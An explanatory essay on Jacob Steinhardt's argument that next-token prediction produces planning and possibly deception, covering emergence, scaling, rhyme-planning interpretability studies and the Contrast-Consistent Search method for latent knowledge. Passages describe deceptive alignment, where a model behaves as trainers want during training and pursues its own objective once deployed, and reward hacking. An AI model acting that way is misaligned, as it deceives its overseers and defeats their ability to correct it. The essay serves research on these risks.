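# Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 account of what next-token predictors learn

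## The post and the ideas it builds on

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, a February 2023 post on his blog Bounded Regret, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt argued that a language model trained only to predict text will tend to acquire any ability that improves its predictions, including planning. He was responding to the idea that, if planning makes AI systems dangerous, developers could train them only on short-term prediction. Steinhardt thought such models would plan less than systems trained to pursue rewards, but would still acquire most of the machinery for planning, because the people who write text have plans, and so do the people they write about. He put the chance above 50% that deception and stronger optimization would both lead to reward hacking in future models, in which a system scores well on its training reward without doing what its designers wanted.

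Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit lab that launched in October 2024 and builds open tools for understanding AI systems.

Steinhardt did not claim in the post that text predictors come to track the truth. Separate research on latent knowledge, some of it his own, addresses that question.

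### Publication and reception

Steinhardt copies many of his blog posts to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The copy of this one, posted under the username jsteinhardt, is dated 20 February 2023 and has 64 points (the forum's tally of votes) and no comments. By comparison, his June 2023 post on what a language model of 2030 might look like has 185 points and 43 comments.

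The post also reached readers through the governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, which used it as a reading narrated by Perrin Walker of TYPE III AUDIO. The course introduced newcomers to the argument but left no record of what they thought of it, so there is little direct criticism to report.

Most of the relevant debate is about the ideas behind the post, not the post itself. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding these models requires considering the problem they were trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. Steinhardt starts from much the same idea but uses it to forecast abilities that have yet to appear, while McCoy and colleagues use it to explain models' limitations as well as their strengths.

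Steinhardt's LessWrong list for 2023, which covers only the posts he copied to the forum, has nothing called "Intuitions about Large Language Models". Jason Wei wrote an essay with nearly that title, *Six intuitions about large language models*. Wei's essay is easy to confuse with Steinhardt's account because its first intuition is that predicting the next word across a huge body of text amounts to learning many tasks at once.

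### Next-token prediction and training loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to the token that comes next, given the text before it. In *Intuitions on language models*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Wei (2024) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to". The candidates for the next word range from "aardvark" to "zucchini" and include "drink" and "study". The model gives every candidate a probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

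Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so as to push down the training loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token on average. The usual formula for a single token is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the sentence about Dartmouth continues with "study". If the model had given "study" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If more training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22. A probability of 1 would bring it to zero, but no model can manage that on most real text, because the earlier words do not settle what a student does at the weekend.

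The training loss is the average of this number over all the tokens in the training text, so a large improvement on a few tokens may barely change it. If one token in a thousand depends on doing a sum correctly, and the model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 0.1 to giving it 0.9, it will go from getting most sums wrong to getting most of them right, but the average loss will drop by only about 0.002.

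Loss falls predictably as developers make models larger and train them on more data. These regularities, called scaling laws, let a developer estimate a large model's loss before training it. They don't predict what the model will be able to do, because the same small drop in loss could come from getting better at arithmetic or from learning more facts about Dartmouth. Steinhardt had been worrying for more than a year about this difficulty of predicting abilities from loss.

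### More Is Different for AI

In January 2022 Steinhardt began a series of posts on how to think about future machine-learning systems. The introduction, *More Is Different for AI* (2022), describes two approaches to their risks. In the Engineering approach, researchers start from problems that existing systems have and ask which will get worse. In the Philosophy approach, they start from the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for any system of the time. The best-known example of the Philosophy approach is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

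Steinhardt came mostly from the Engineering side, where he put the typical researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%. He had come to believe that Engineering itself gives a reason to take thought experiments seriously. Engineers forecast by extending trends, and trends in machine learning have broken often enough that the same method predicts more breaks.

The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that quantitative changes can lead to qualitatively different phenomena. In traffic, for example, 10,000 cars might cross a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 cars on the road at once could take over an hour. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt defined emergence as a qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and he reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. The division of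 labour in human societies therefore counts as emergence, even though it developed gradually as populations grew.

He gave four main examples from the history of AI:

- **Storage.** IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although Warren Weaver had proposed the approach in 1949. The model needed a corpus of 2.87 million sentences. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars.
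- **Computing power.** Deep neural networks tend to lose to simpler algorithms when data and computing power are scarce, and pull far ahead when both are plentiful. Machine translation changed its methods almost completely as a result.
- **Few-shot learning.** OpenAI's GPT-3 could take on a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, though nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. On one translation test its score went from 5 to 25 between a version with 100 million parameters and one with 400 million.
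- **Grokking.** Power and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained on small logic and mathematics datasets got every training example right after 1,000 steps and almost every new example wrong. After around 100,000 steps accuracy on new examples suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

Some of these examples support Steinhardt's 2023 argument better than others. Few-shot learning and grokking are directly relevant to forecasting new abilities because they are changes in what a trained network can do. Cheap storage and fast hardware instead changed which methods researchers chose. Grokking is also hard to forecast from training loss, which was already small long before accuracy on new examples improved.

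Steinhardt dated the shifts to around 1995, around 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that breaks in trend were becoming more frequent. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for that. He acknowledged in a note that selection and recency had probably skewed the list, but he expected the conclusion to hold under a more careful count and offered to bet on further phase transitions.

One reader objected that all the evidence in the post came from Engineering. At most, the reader wrote, it showed that phase transitions are hard to predict, not that Philosophy predicts them any better. Steinhardt replied that he did not think Engineering was inferior. He thought machine learning defaulted to about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he wanted something closer to an even split. But the reader was right about the evidence. A record of surprises shows that extending trends is unreliable, but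 the case for thought experiments needs other support.

### Why thought experiments

Steinhardt made that case on 18 January 2022 in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022). He uses "anchor" for a class of things similar enough to future AI systems to base predictions on. Current systems are the obvious anchor, and he thought them a good starting point, but studying them cannot reveal an ability that no current system has. Humans are another anchor, since a forecaster can list what people do well and machines do badly, and expect machines to catch up eventually. Analogies with people are risky because they are very persuasive but have, in Steinhardt's view, a mixed record at best.

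Steinhardt's third anchor is the ideal optimizer, which involves assuming that a system pursues some objective perfectly and working out what it would do. The resulting predictions often conflict with experience of current systems and are less intuitive than comparisons with people. He considered this an advantage, because if the other two anchors both give an incomplete picture, a forecaster should want a perspective that is independent of them.

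He also proposed a thought experiment. Training changes a network slowly, through many small adjustments to its parameters, but a model can also learn within a single session from the text it is given. Suppose most of a system's learning came to happen within sessions, as it might for a digital assistant that works for long stretches. Its behaviour might then depend less on how its developers had trained it and more on whatever drives it happened to have. The change could be sudden, because learning within a session is fast.

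Steinhardt acknowledged in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* that treating a neural network as an ideal optimizer ignores most of what researchers know about neural networks. For example, neural networks often generalize in natural ways, and researchers can inspect their internal representations. Thought experiments also often get details wrong. Early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

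In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt weights different guides to future systems by how much he trusts them: 4 for current systems, 3 for complex systems such as brains and economies, 2 for thought experiments, and 0.3 for humans. He thought someone could reasonably reverse the 2:1 ratio between current systems and thought experiments, but not favor either one by 5:1. One commenter found it hard to assign such weights without a specific question, since a future system will probably resemble people in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements are better, but defended the list as a quick way to reveal hidden ones. The numbers are probably best read as a statement of attitude.

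The series works through one thought experiment at length. In *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022), Steinhardt considered a model that already has its own objective and is good at long-term planning. Such a model would do best to behave as its trainers want during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and to pursue its own objective once in use. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Steinhardt first thought the story was crazy, then realized he thought so because it requires long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and the systems he knew were bad at both. That is a poor reason to dismiss the story if these abilities can emerge with scale.

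He was also unsure why a model would come to maximize a fixed objective, and he thought specific, complicated stories about the future were almost always wrong. He ended up expecting something roughly like the story, but with many different details.

Steinhardt still considered experiments important. In the introduction to the series, he says his biggest disagreement with Philosophy is that he believes findings from current systems carry over surprisingly well to future ones. He cites, among other cases, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as he knew they still affected every neural network in 2022, despite large changes in network design and training.

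### Forecasting a sudden change

The series lacked a way to tell which abilities to expect. Steinhardt came close to saying so when he compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built from uranium in Chicago. A pile of 56 layers would do nothing, but a pile of 57, left alone, would kill everyone in the vicinity. Fermi knew from theory and careful monitoring that the threshold lay between the two, and he had cadmium rods ready to damp the reaction. Steinhardt wrote that AI researchers had no equivalent of the rods and no measure of how close they were to a similar threshold.

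In a footnote to the same post, Steinhardt wrote that emergence does not justify predicting just any ability, and that a forecaster needs some reason to expect a particular one. His reason for expecting long-term planning and awareness of the environment was that both are useful for a wide variety of tasks.

In the 2023 post, Steinhardt turned this remark into a method. He asked how anyone can predict emergent properties, given that they are "by nature discontinuous", and answered with two principles. The first links new abilities to lower training loss, and the second is about complex heuristics replacing simpler ones. Training loss is the closest thing in his argument to Fermi's instruments, but it is a much cruder measure. It can show that an ability is likely to emerge, but not how large a model must be before it does.

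The phrase "by nature discontinuous" is also stronger than Steinhardt's definition from a year earlier, under which emergence could be gradual and only phase transitions had to be sharp. If an ability grows gradually, researchers can measure weak versions of it in today's models and track its progress, so they need a theory most for abilities that appear suddenly.

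## Why predicting the next token should produce new abilities

### Abilities that would lower the loss

Steinhardt's first principle starts from the scaling laws. Loss keeps falling with scale, so larger models must be getting better at predicting something. Steinhardt considered an ability a good candidate to appear in future models if it would lower the loss and existing models lacked it.

Steinhardt checked this principle about loss against abilities that had already appeared. One was in-context learning, which includes GPT-3's few-shot translation. A model that can identify the kind of task in a passage can better predict the rest of it, and Olsson and colleagues had argued in 2022 that one form of in-context learning appears at the same time as a bend in the training loss. Arithmetic helps a model predict text that contains sums, and judging whether evidence supports a claim helps it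 predict text that contains arguments from evidence.

Arithmetic also helps predict text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. They found a component that becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same component was active when the model predicted the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

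These successes were easier to achieve than they seem, because Steinhardt already knew which abilities had appeared, and learning almost any skill that people show in writing would lower the loss a little. The principle suggests many candidate abilities but doesn't rank them.

In a footnote, he also gave reasons why a candidate ability might never appear. The loss could level off above zero, or other abilities could be enough to bring it to zero. The network's design also sets limits. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot fit a calculation that needs many more successive steps into a single prediction. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

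### Competing heuristics

The loss principle is less helpful for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Steinhardt called this the most striking recent example of emergence. On several tasks, writing out steps made smaller models worse and helped only very large ones. He thought the steps confused the smaller models because these models could not sustain a long chain of correct reasoning.

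If a problem takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will get all five right only 17% of the time, and might do better by guessing the answer outright. At 95% per step, it will get all five right 77% of the time.

Steinhardt's second principle, competing heuristics, generalizes from this case. A simple way of doing a task usually works best for small models with little data, and a more complex way works better for large models with more. New behaviour can appear when the complex way overtakes the simple one. With chain-of-thought reasoning, people made the switch by learning to phrase their questions differently. A network can also switch internally. Steinhardt's example was a network, studied by Nanda and colleagues, that showed grokking. It first memorized its training examples, then learned a general method, and then dropped the memorized answers.

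To use this principle, a forecaster has to think of the complex heuristic before any model uses it. Steinhardt's main candidate was planning.

### Why text predictors might plan

People usually write with some plan, even if it is only how to end the sentence. When they teach or persuade, they plan further ahead, and their plans depend on what happens outside the text. Steinhardt argued that a model will predict their words better if it can simulate this planning. Much text also describes people with plans. A novel may follow a character for years, and predicting what she does next requires some idea of what she is trying to achieve.

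To answer "What do you call someone who studies the stars?", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "astronomer". This example comes from a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Suppose the model doesn't take the coming noun into account and gives "an" a probability of 0.2, since "a" is more common. Its loss on that token is 1.61. If it has already selected "astronomer", it might give "an" a probability of 0.95, which reduces the loss to 0.05.

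Steinhardt also pointed to early signs of planning. Brooks and colleagues had shown that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, could simulate policy iteration, a procedure that improves a strategy by repeatedly evaluating and revising it. Chain-of-thought prompting suggested that models could plan out solutions to reasoning problems. Planning satisfied both of his principles. It would lower the loss, and because it needs several steps to go right, it should overtake simpler methods only in more capable models.

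A model can represent a plan without pursuing it. To continue a scene in which a swindler talks a widow out of her savings, a model needs to track what the swindler wants and what the widow believes. But training rewards the model only for predicting the next words, so if the widow calls the police in the original text, the model does best by predicting that. Steinhardt acknowledged that next-token training has only a short-term reward. He thought that later training for reward, or a prompt that called up a scheming persona, could lead a model to use the same abilities for long-term goals.

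### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged Steinhardt's view that emergent abilities are discontinuous. They argued that many of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They cited Steinhardt's 2022 post on qualitative change among works that raised the worry that dangerous abilities could arrive without warning.

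Their argument starts from the same smoothly falling loss as Steinhardt's. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and treat the digits as independent. For an answer of L digits,

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

expected number of wrong digits = L(1 − p)

Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will see almost none at first and then a sharp rise, although the model has been improving steadily.

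Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, scores jumped when only perfect answers counted, but rose smoothly when each answer was scored by the number of edits needed to correct it. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

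Smooth metrics have problems too. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues object to the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used as a smooth replacement for multiple-choice grades. The Brier score measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a quarter has a much better score, 0.75, but neither model has learned anything about the questions.

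Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they still found a tipping point with continuous metrics. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness of emergence as contested.

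This criticism doesn't undermine the loss principle, which concerns which abilities will appear, not how abruptly. The idea of competing heuristics is more vulnerable, because if steady improvement on each digit is enough to explain a jump in arithmetic scores, the jump is no evidence that the model has switched to a new method. But some switches are real regardless of how researchers score them. For example, a user who changes from direct answers to chain-of-thought reasoning changes what the model does, even if both methods have been improving gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

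### A planning task that next-token training fails

A more direct challenge to Steinhardt's argument is a task where planning would lower the loss but training fails to produce planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed such a task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, using a simple maze. Several paths lead out from a central point and never branch or meet. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections between points, along with the start, which is the centre, and the goal, which is the end of one path. It has to write out the route from start to goal, one point at a time.

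The only hard choice is which path to take first. An easy way to choose is to start at the goal, trace the connections back to the centre, and then write the route in forward order. This requires the model to work out the later points before it writes the first one.

Next-token training makes this solution hard to learn. When a model learns to predict the fourth point on the route, its input includes the correct first three, so it can find the third point in the list of connections and copy whichever point comes next. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. The cheat works for every point except the first one after the centre. Once the model has perfected it, predicting the other points no longer helps it learn to plan, and it has to learn the whole backward search from whether it got that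 first point right. A search with one wrong step gives no better answer than a search with every step wrong, so training can't build on partial success.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new mazes of the same shape they found the right route only about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five, roughly what picking a path at random would achieve. When the researchers placed the models on a random path to check for the cheat, the models nearly always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers trained some of the models for up to 500 passes through the data to rule out a late improvement like grokking.

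The same networks could learn the task in other ways. Even models trained from scratch succeeded when asked for the route in reverse. The researchers also tried hiding the correct earlier points during training, which made the cheat impossible. The models usually couldn't learn the task this way, but they did on some of the easier mazes.

In the maze, the model never learns a good plan. This differs from the familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer will contain at least one mistake about 87% of the time, even if the model has learned a good plan.

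The result shows that the loss principle is incomplete, because an ability that would lower the loss must also be learnable through steps that each improve the predictions a little. With five paths, guessing the first point gives an average loss of at least 1.6 on that token. Planning would remove that loss, so by Steinhardt's reasoning it is an ideal candidate for a new ability, but the cheat removes the steps by which the model could learn it.

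It is much less clear how often ordinary text has this structure. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories do, because an author may settle a character's backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory will later resolve. Ordinary text also contains many easier planning problems, such as choosing between "a" and "an", which could provide the intermediate steps that the maze lacks.

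### Errors left over from prediction

McCoy and colleagues found another limit on the abilities that next-token training produces. They tested five models on tasks with a fixed procedure, such as decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a set number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. In a coded sentence about names that people "chanted for security reasons", it decoded "chanted" as "changed". Its accuracy at reversing lists of words also fell, from 97% when the answer was likely to 53% when it was unlikely.

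Their explanation comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given a coded message is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a cipher exactly, so the second factor should make no difference. But there is always some uncertainty in a model's estimate of the first factor, so the second can shift its answer towards text that sounds likely.

The frequency of a task also matters. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the internet, and under 3% with any other shift. This fits the loss principle if a forecaster considers how much an ability would reduce the loss. A general method for ciphers would improve predictions on very few tokens, so there is little pressure to learn it. The results fit less well with the idea that one heuristic replaces another, because GPT-4 still tends to choose likely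 text even though it can decode some messages.

OpenAI's o1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps, still showed both tendencies, but more weakly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. GPT-4 and o1 are now far behind the best models, so these scores don't show what current systems can do.

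### Looking for plans inside models

The best-known evidence that language models plan comes from rhyming verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model was already considering possible rhymes, rather than looking for one only when it reached the last word.

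They then altered these components to test whether they mattered. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". When they inserted a different planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had not planned in the others or their tools had failed to detect a plan.

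The model in this experiment is a commercial assistant whose training went beyond text prediction, so it is an imperfect test of Steinhardt's claim. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including versions without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. At the end of the first line, the researchers altered the models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards a rhyme in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They concluded that such planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

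*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports less favourable results under a stricter test, which counts a word as planned only if it also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. The test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right. Boosting the activity of "accountant" inside the models made "an" more likely, so the coming noun did influence the earlier word.

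The same models planned much less when writing couplets, and used the first line to choose the rhyme only near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately whether models have information about a coming rhyme and whether they use it. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to predict the rhyme at the line break. The probes worked better on larger models in all three families tested. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines used the other poem's rhyme. The swap had almost no effect in every other model, including one with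 70 billion parameters, because those models still relied on the rhyming word in the first line.

Jacopin (2026) reached a similar result in *Planning or Improvisation?* with four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. A swap at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. He thought this limited how far Anthropic's finding extends but did not refute it, because his models were much smaller and his tools less fine-grained.

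Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers intervene. Changing the last word of the first line can change the rhyme even in a model that does no planning, because the model uses that word later to produce the rhyme. The changes Maar and colleagues saw in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning, but the tests at the line break suggest that most open models do not store a plan there.

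All these plans are also very short. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports similarly limited foresight during chain-of-thought reasoning, except on tasks with a regular structure. Such short plans are far from following a character's intentions through a novel, though a model can do some of that by rereading what it has already written.

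Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models may turn to it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. They add that next-token training may also weaken the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. They expect reinforcement learning on text the model has written itself to encourage planning more strongly, because the model must continue from its own mistakes.

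## Whether next-token predictors come to represent truth

Steinhardt's 2023 post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, has little on truth. He remarked that judging evidence should lower the loss, and that pre-training text, the large body of text a model first learns to predict, contains plenty of information about truthful behaviour and comparatively little about how to deceive people overtly. He inferred that models with little further training would "tend towards truth or mild deception", which is a claim about their behaviour. Two months earlier, in a paper with Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and Dan Klein, he had taken up the separate question of whether models also represent internally what is true.

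### Prediction rewards errors too

Steinhardt's loss principle has mixed implications for whether next-token predictors come to represent truth. Representing facts helps a model predict text that states them correctly, but people also write false things, and a good predictor has to predict those too.

Suppose 70% of writers finish the sentence "Bulls charge at the cape because of its" with "colour", which is wrong, and 30% with "movement", which is right. A model that gives "colour" a probability of 0.7 and "movement" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that token, compared with 3.23 for a model that gives "colour" 0.01 and "movement" 0.99.

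Recognizing truth could still lower the loss indirectly. A writer who has already got several facts wrong is more likely to get another wrong, so a model that can spot the earlier mistakes can better predict the next one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. "The minister did not resign" contains a "false" event even if the article is accurate.

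Their experiment with a very small transformer is more informative. Each training example had four tokens: a subject and its attribute, then another subject and its attribute, such as France, Paris, Churchill, British. In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes were right, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it is reading will predict the last token better. If there are very many possible attributes, it saves

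H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

on that token. The saving is largest, at 0.69, when half the examples are true, and only 0.06 when 99% are.

The network first memorized the facts, and later its activations came to separate true examples from false ones. In a simplified version that the researchers analysed mathematically, the network compares the attribute in the text with the one it has memorized. Matching attributes partly cancel and leave smaller activations. The network then rescales all activations to the same size, which makes its next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

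"True" in this experiment means only the attribute that usually follows the subject in the training data. If most of the training text were wrong about bulls, the same mechanism would treat "colour" as the true answer.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for latent knowledge, meaning information in a model's activations that its output may not state. They worried that a model that imitates people might repeat their misconceptions, and that one that learns to please human raters might write falsehoods the raters can't detect. They therefore wanted a method that relied on neither the model's answers nor human labels.

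Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the language model's activations on both texts. The most obvious difference within each pair is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Ideally, the main difference left is that one text is true and the other false.

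A probe then converts the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p(x+) for the "Yes" text and p(x−) for the "No" text. Training adjusts only the probe, to minimize the sum of two terms averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to more than one. The confidence loss is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both texts has no consistency loss but has a confidence loss of 0.25. The confidence loss wouldn't work by itself either, since a probe could minimize it by giving every text a probability of 0. To answer the question, CCS averages 0.9 with 1 − 0.2 and gets a probability of 0.85 for "Yes".

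Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort texts into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment scored better on the test questions, so accuracy could not fall below 50%. They described a way to make the choice without labels, but did not use it in these evaluations.

They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. For comparison, they also asked the models directly, correcting for any bias towards one answer, and trained a probe on labelled examples to estimate the highest accuracy CCS could reach.

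| Model | Direct answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS beat direct answers by four points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. The average leaves out T0 because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. GPT-J is the most relevant model, since it is the only one of the six designed purely to predict the next token. CCS beat GPT-J's direct answers by almost six points, but its accuracy was 61.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

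Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrong answers to other questions. Most models were unaffected. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unusual format may have lowered the accuracy of the direct answers, since a footnote reports that starting with correct answers had a similar effect. The results therefore don't establish that the model still had the right answers internally while giving wrong ones. When CCS used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, the misleading prompt lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%.

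### What CCS finds

Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, objected that Burns and colleagues had measured accuracy against the correct answers, not against what the models knew. If a model has learned a misconception, a perfect method for reading its latent knowledge should output that misconception, but this measure would count the output as an error.

Burns separately argued that a model much more knowledgeable than people might represent both what a human would say and what the model takes to be true. He expected few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and then identify the model's own view. One way to do this would be to use questions that no human can answer, where a feature for human opinion should stay near 50% and the feature for the model's own view should indicate confidence. This was Burns's forecast, not a result of the paper.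 He guessed that 2022 models represented only something like what a human would call true.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) thought a language model would learn many sets of beliefs that can be as consistent as the truth. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Steinhardt's loss principle supports their view, because it implies that training favors learning beliefs that improve prediction.

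They also proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over other features. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This probe has a perfect CCS loss, although it only indicates whether the number of words is even. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could compute every such property.

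In practice, CCS easily picked up features of the prompts other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes had learned to distinguish the two words instead. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers acknowledged that the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one in Alice's opinion.

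A subtler test avoided this problem. In it, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, where the prompt didn't state her answer, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

Most of CCS's success seems to come from the contrast pairs, not its loss. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that here finds the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most. It averaged 70.1%, only about a point below CCS, even though it doesn't require a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values.

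### Probes trained with labels

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a probe on statements they know to be true or false, but they can do this only where people can judge the answer.

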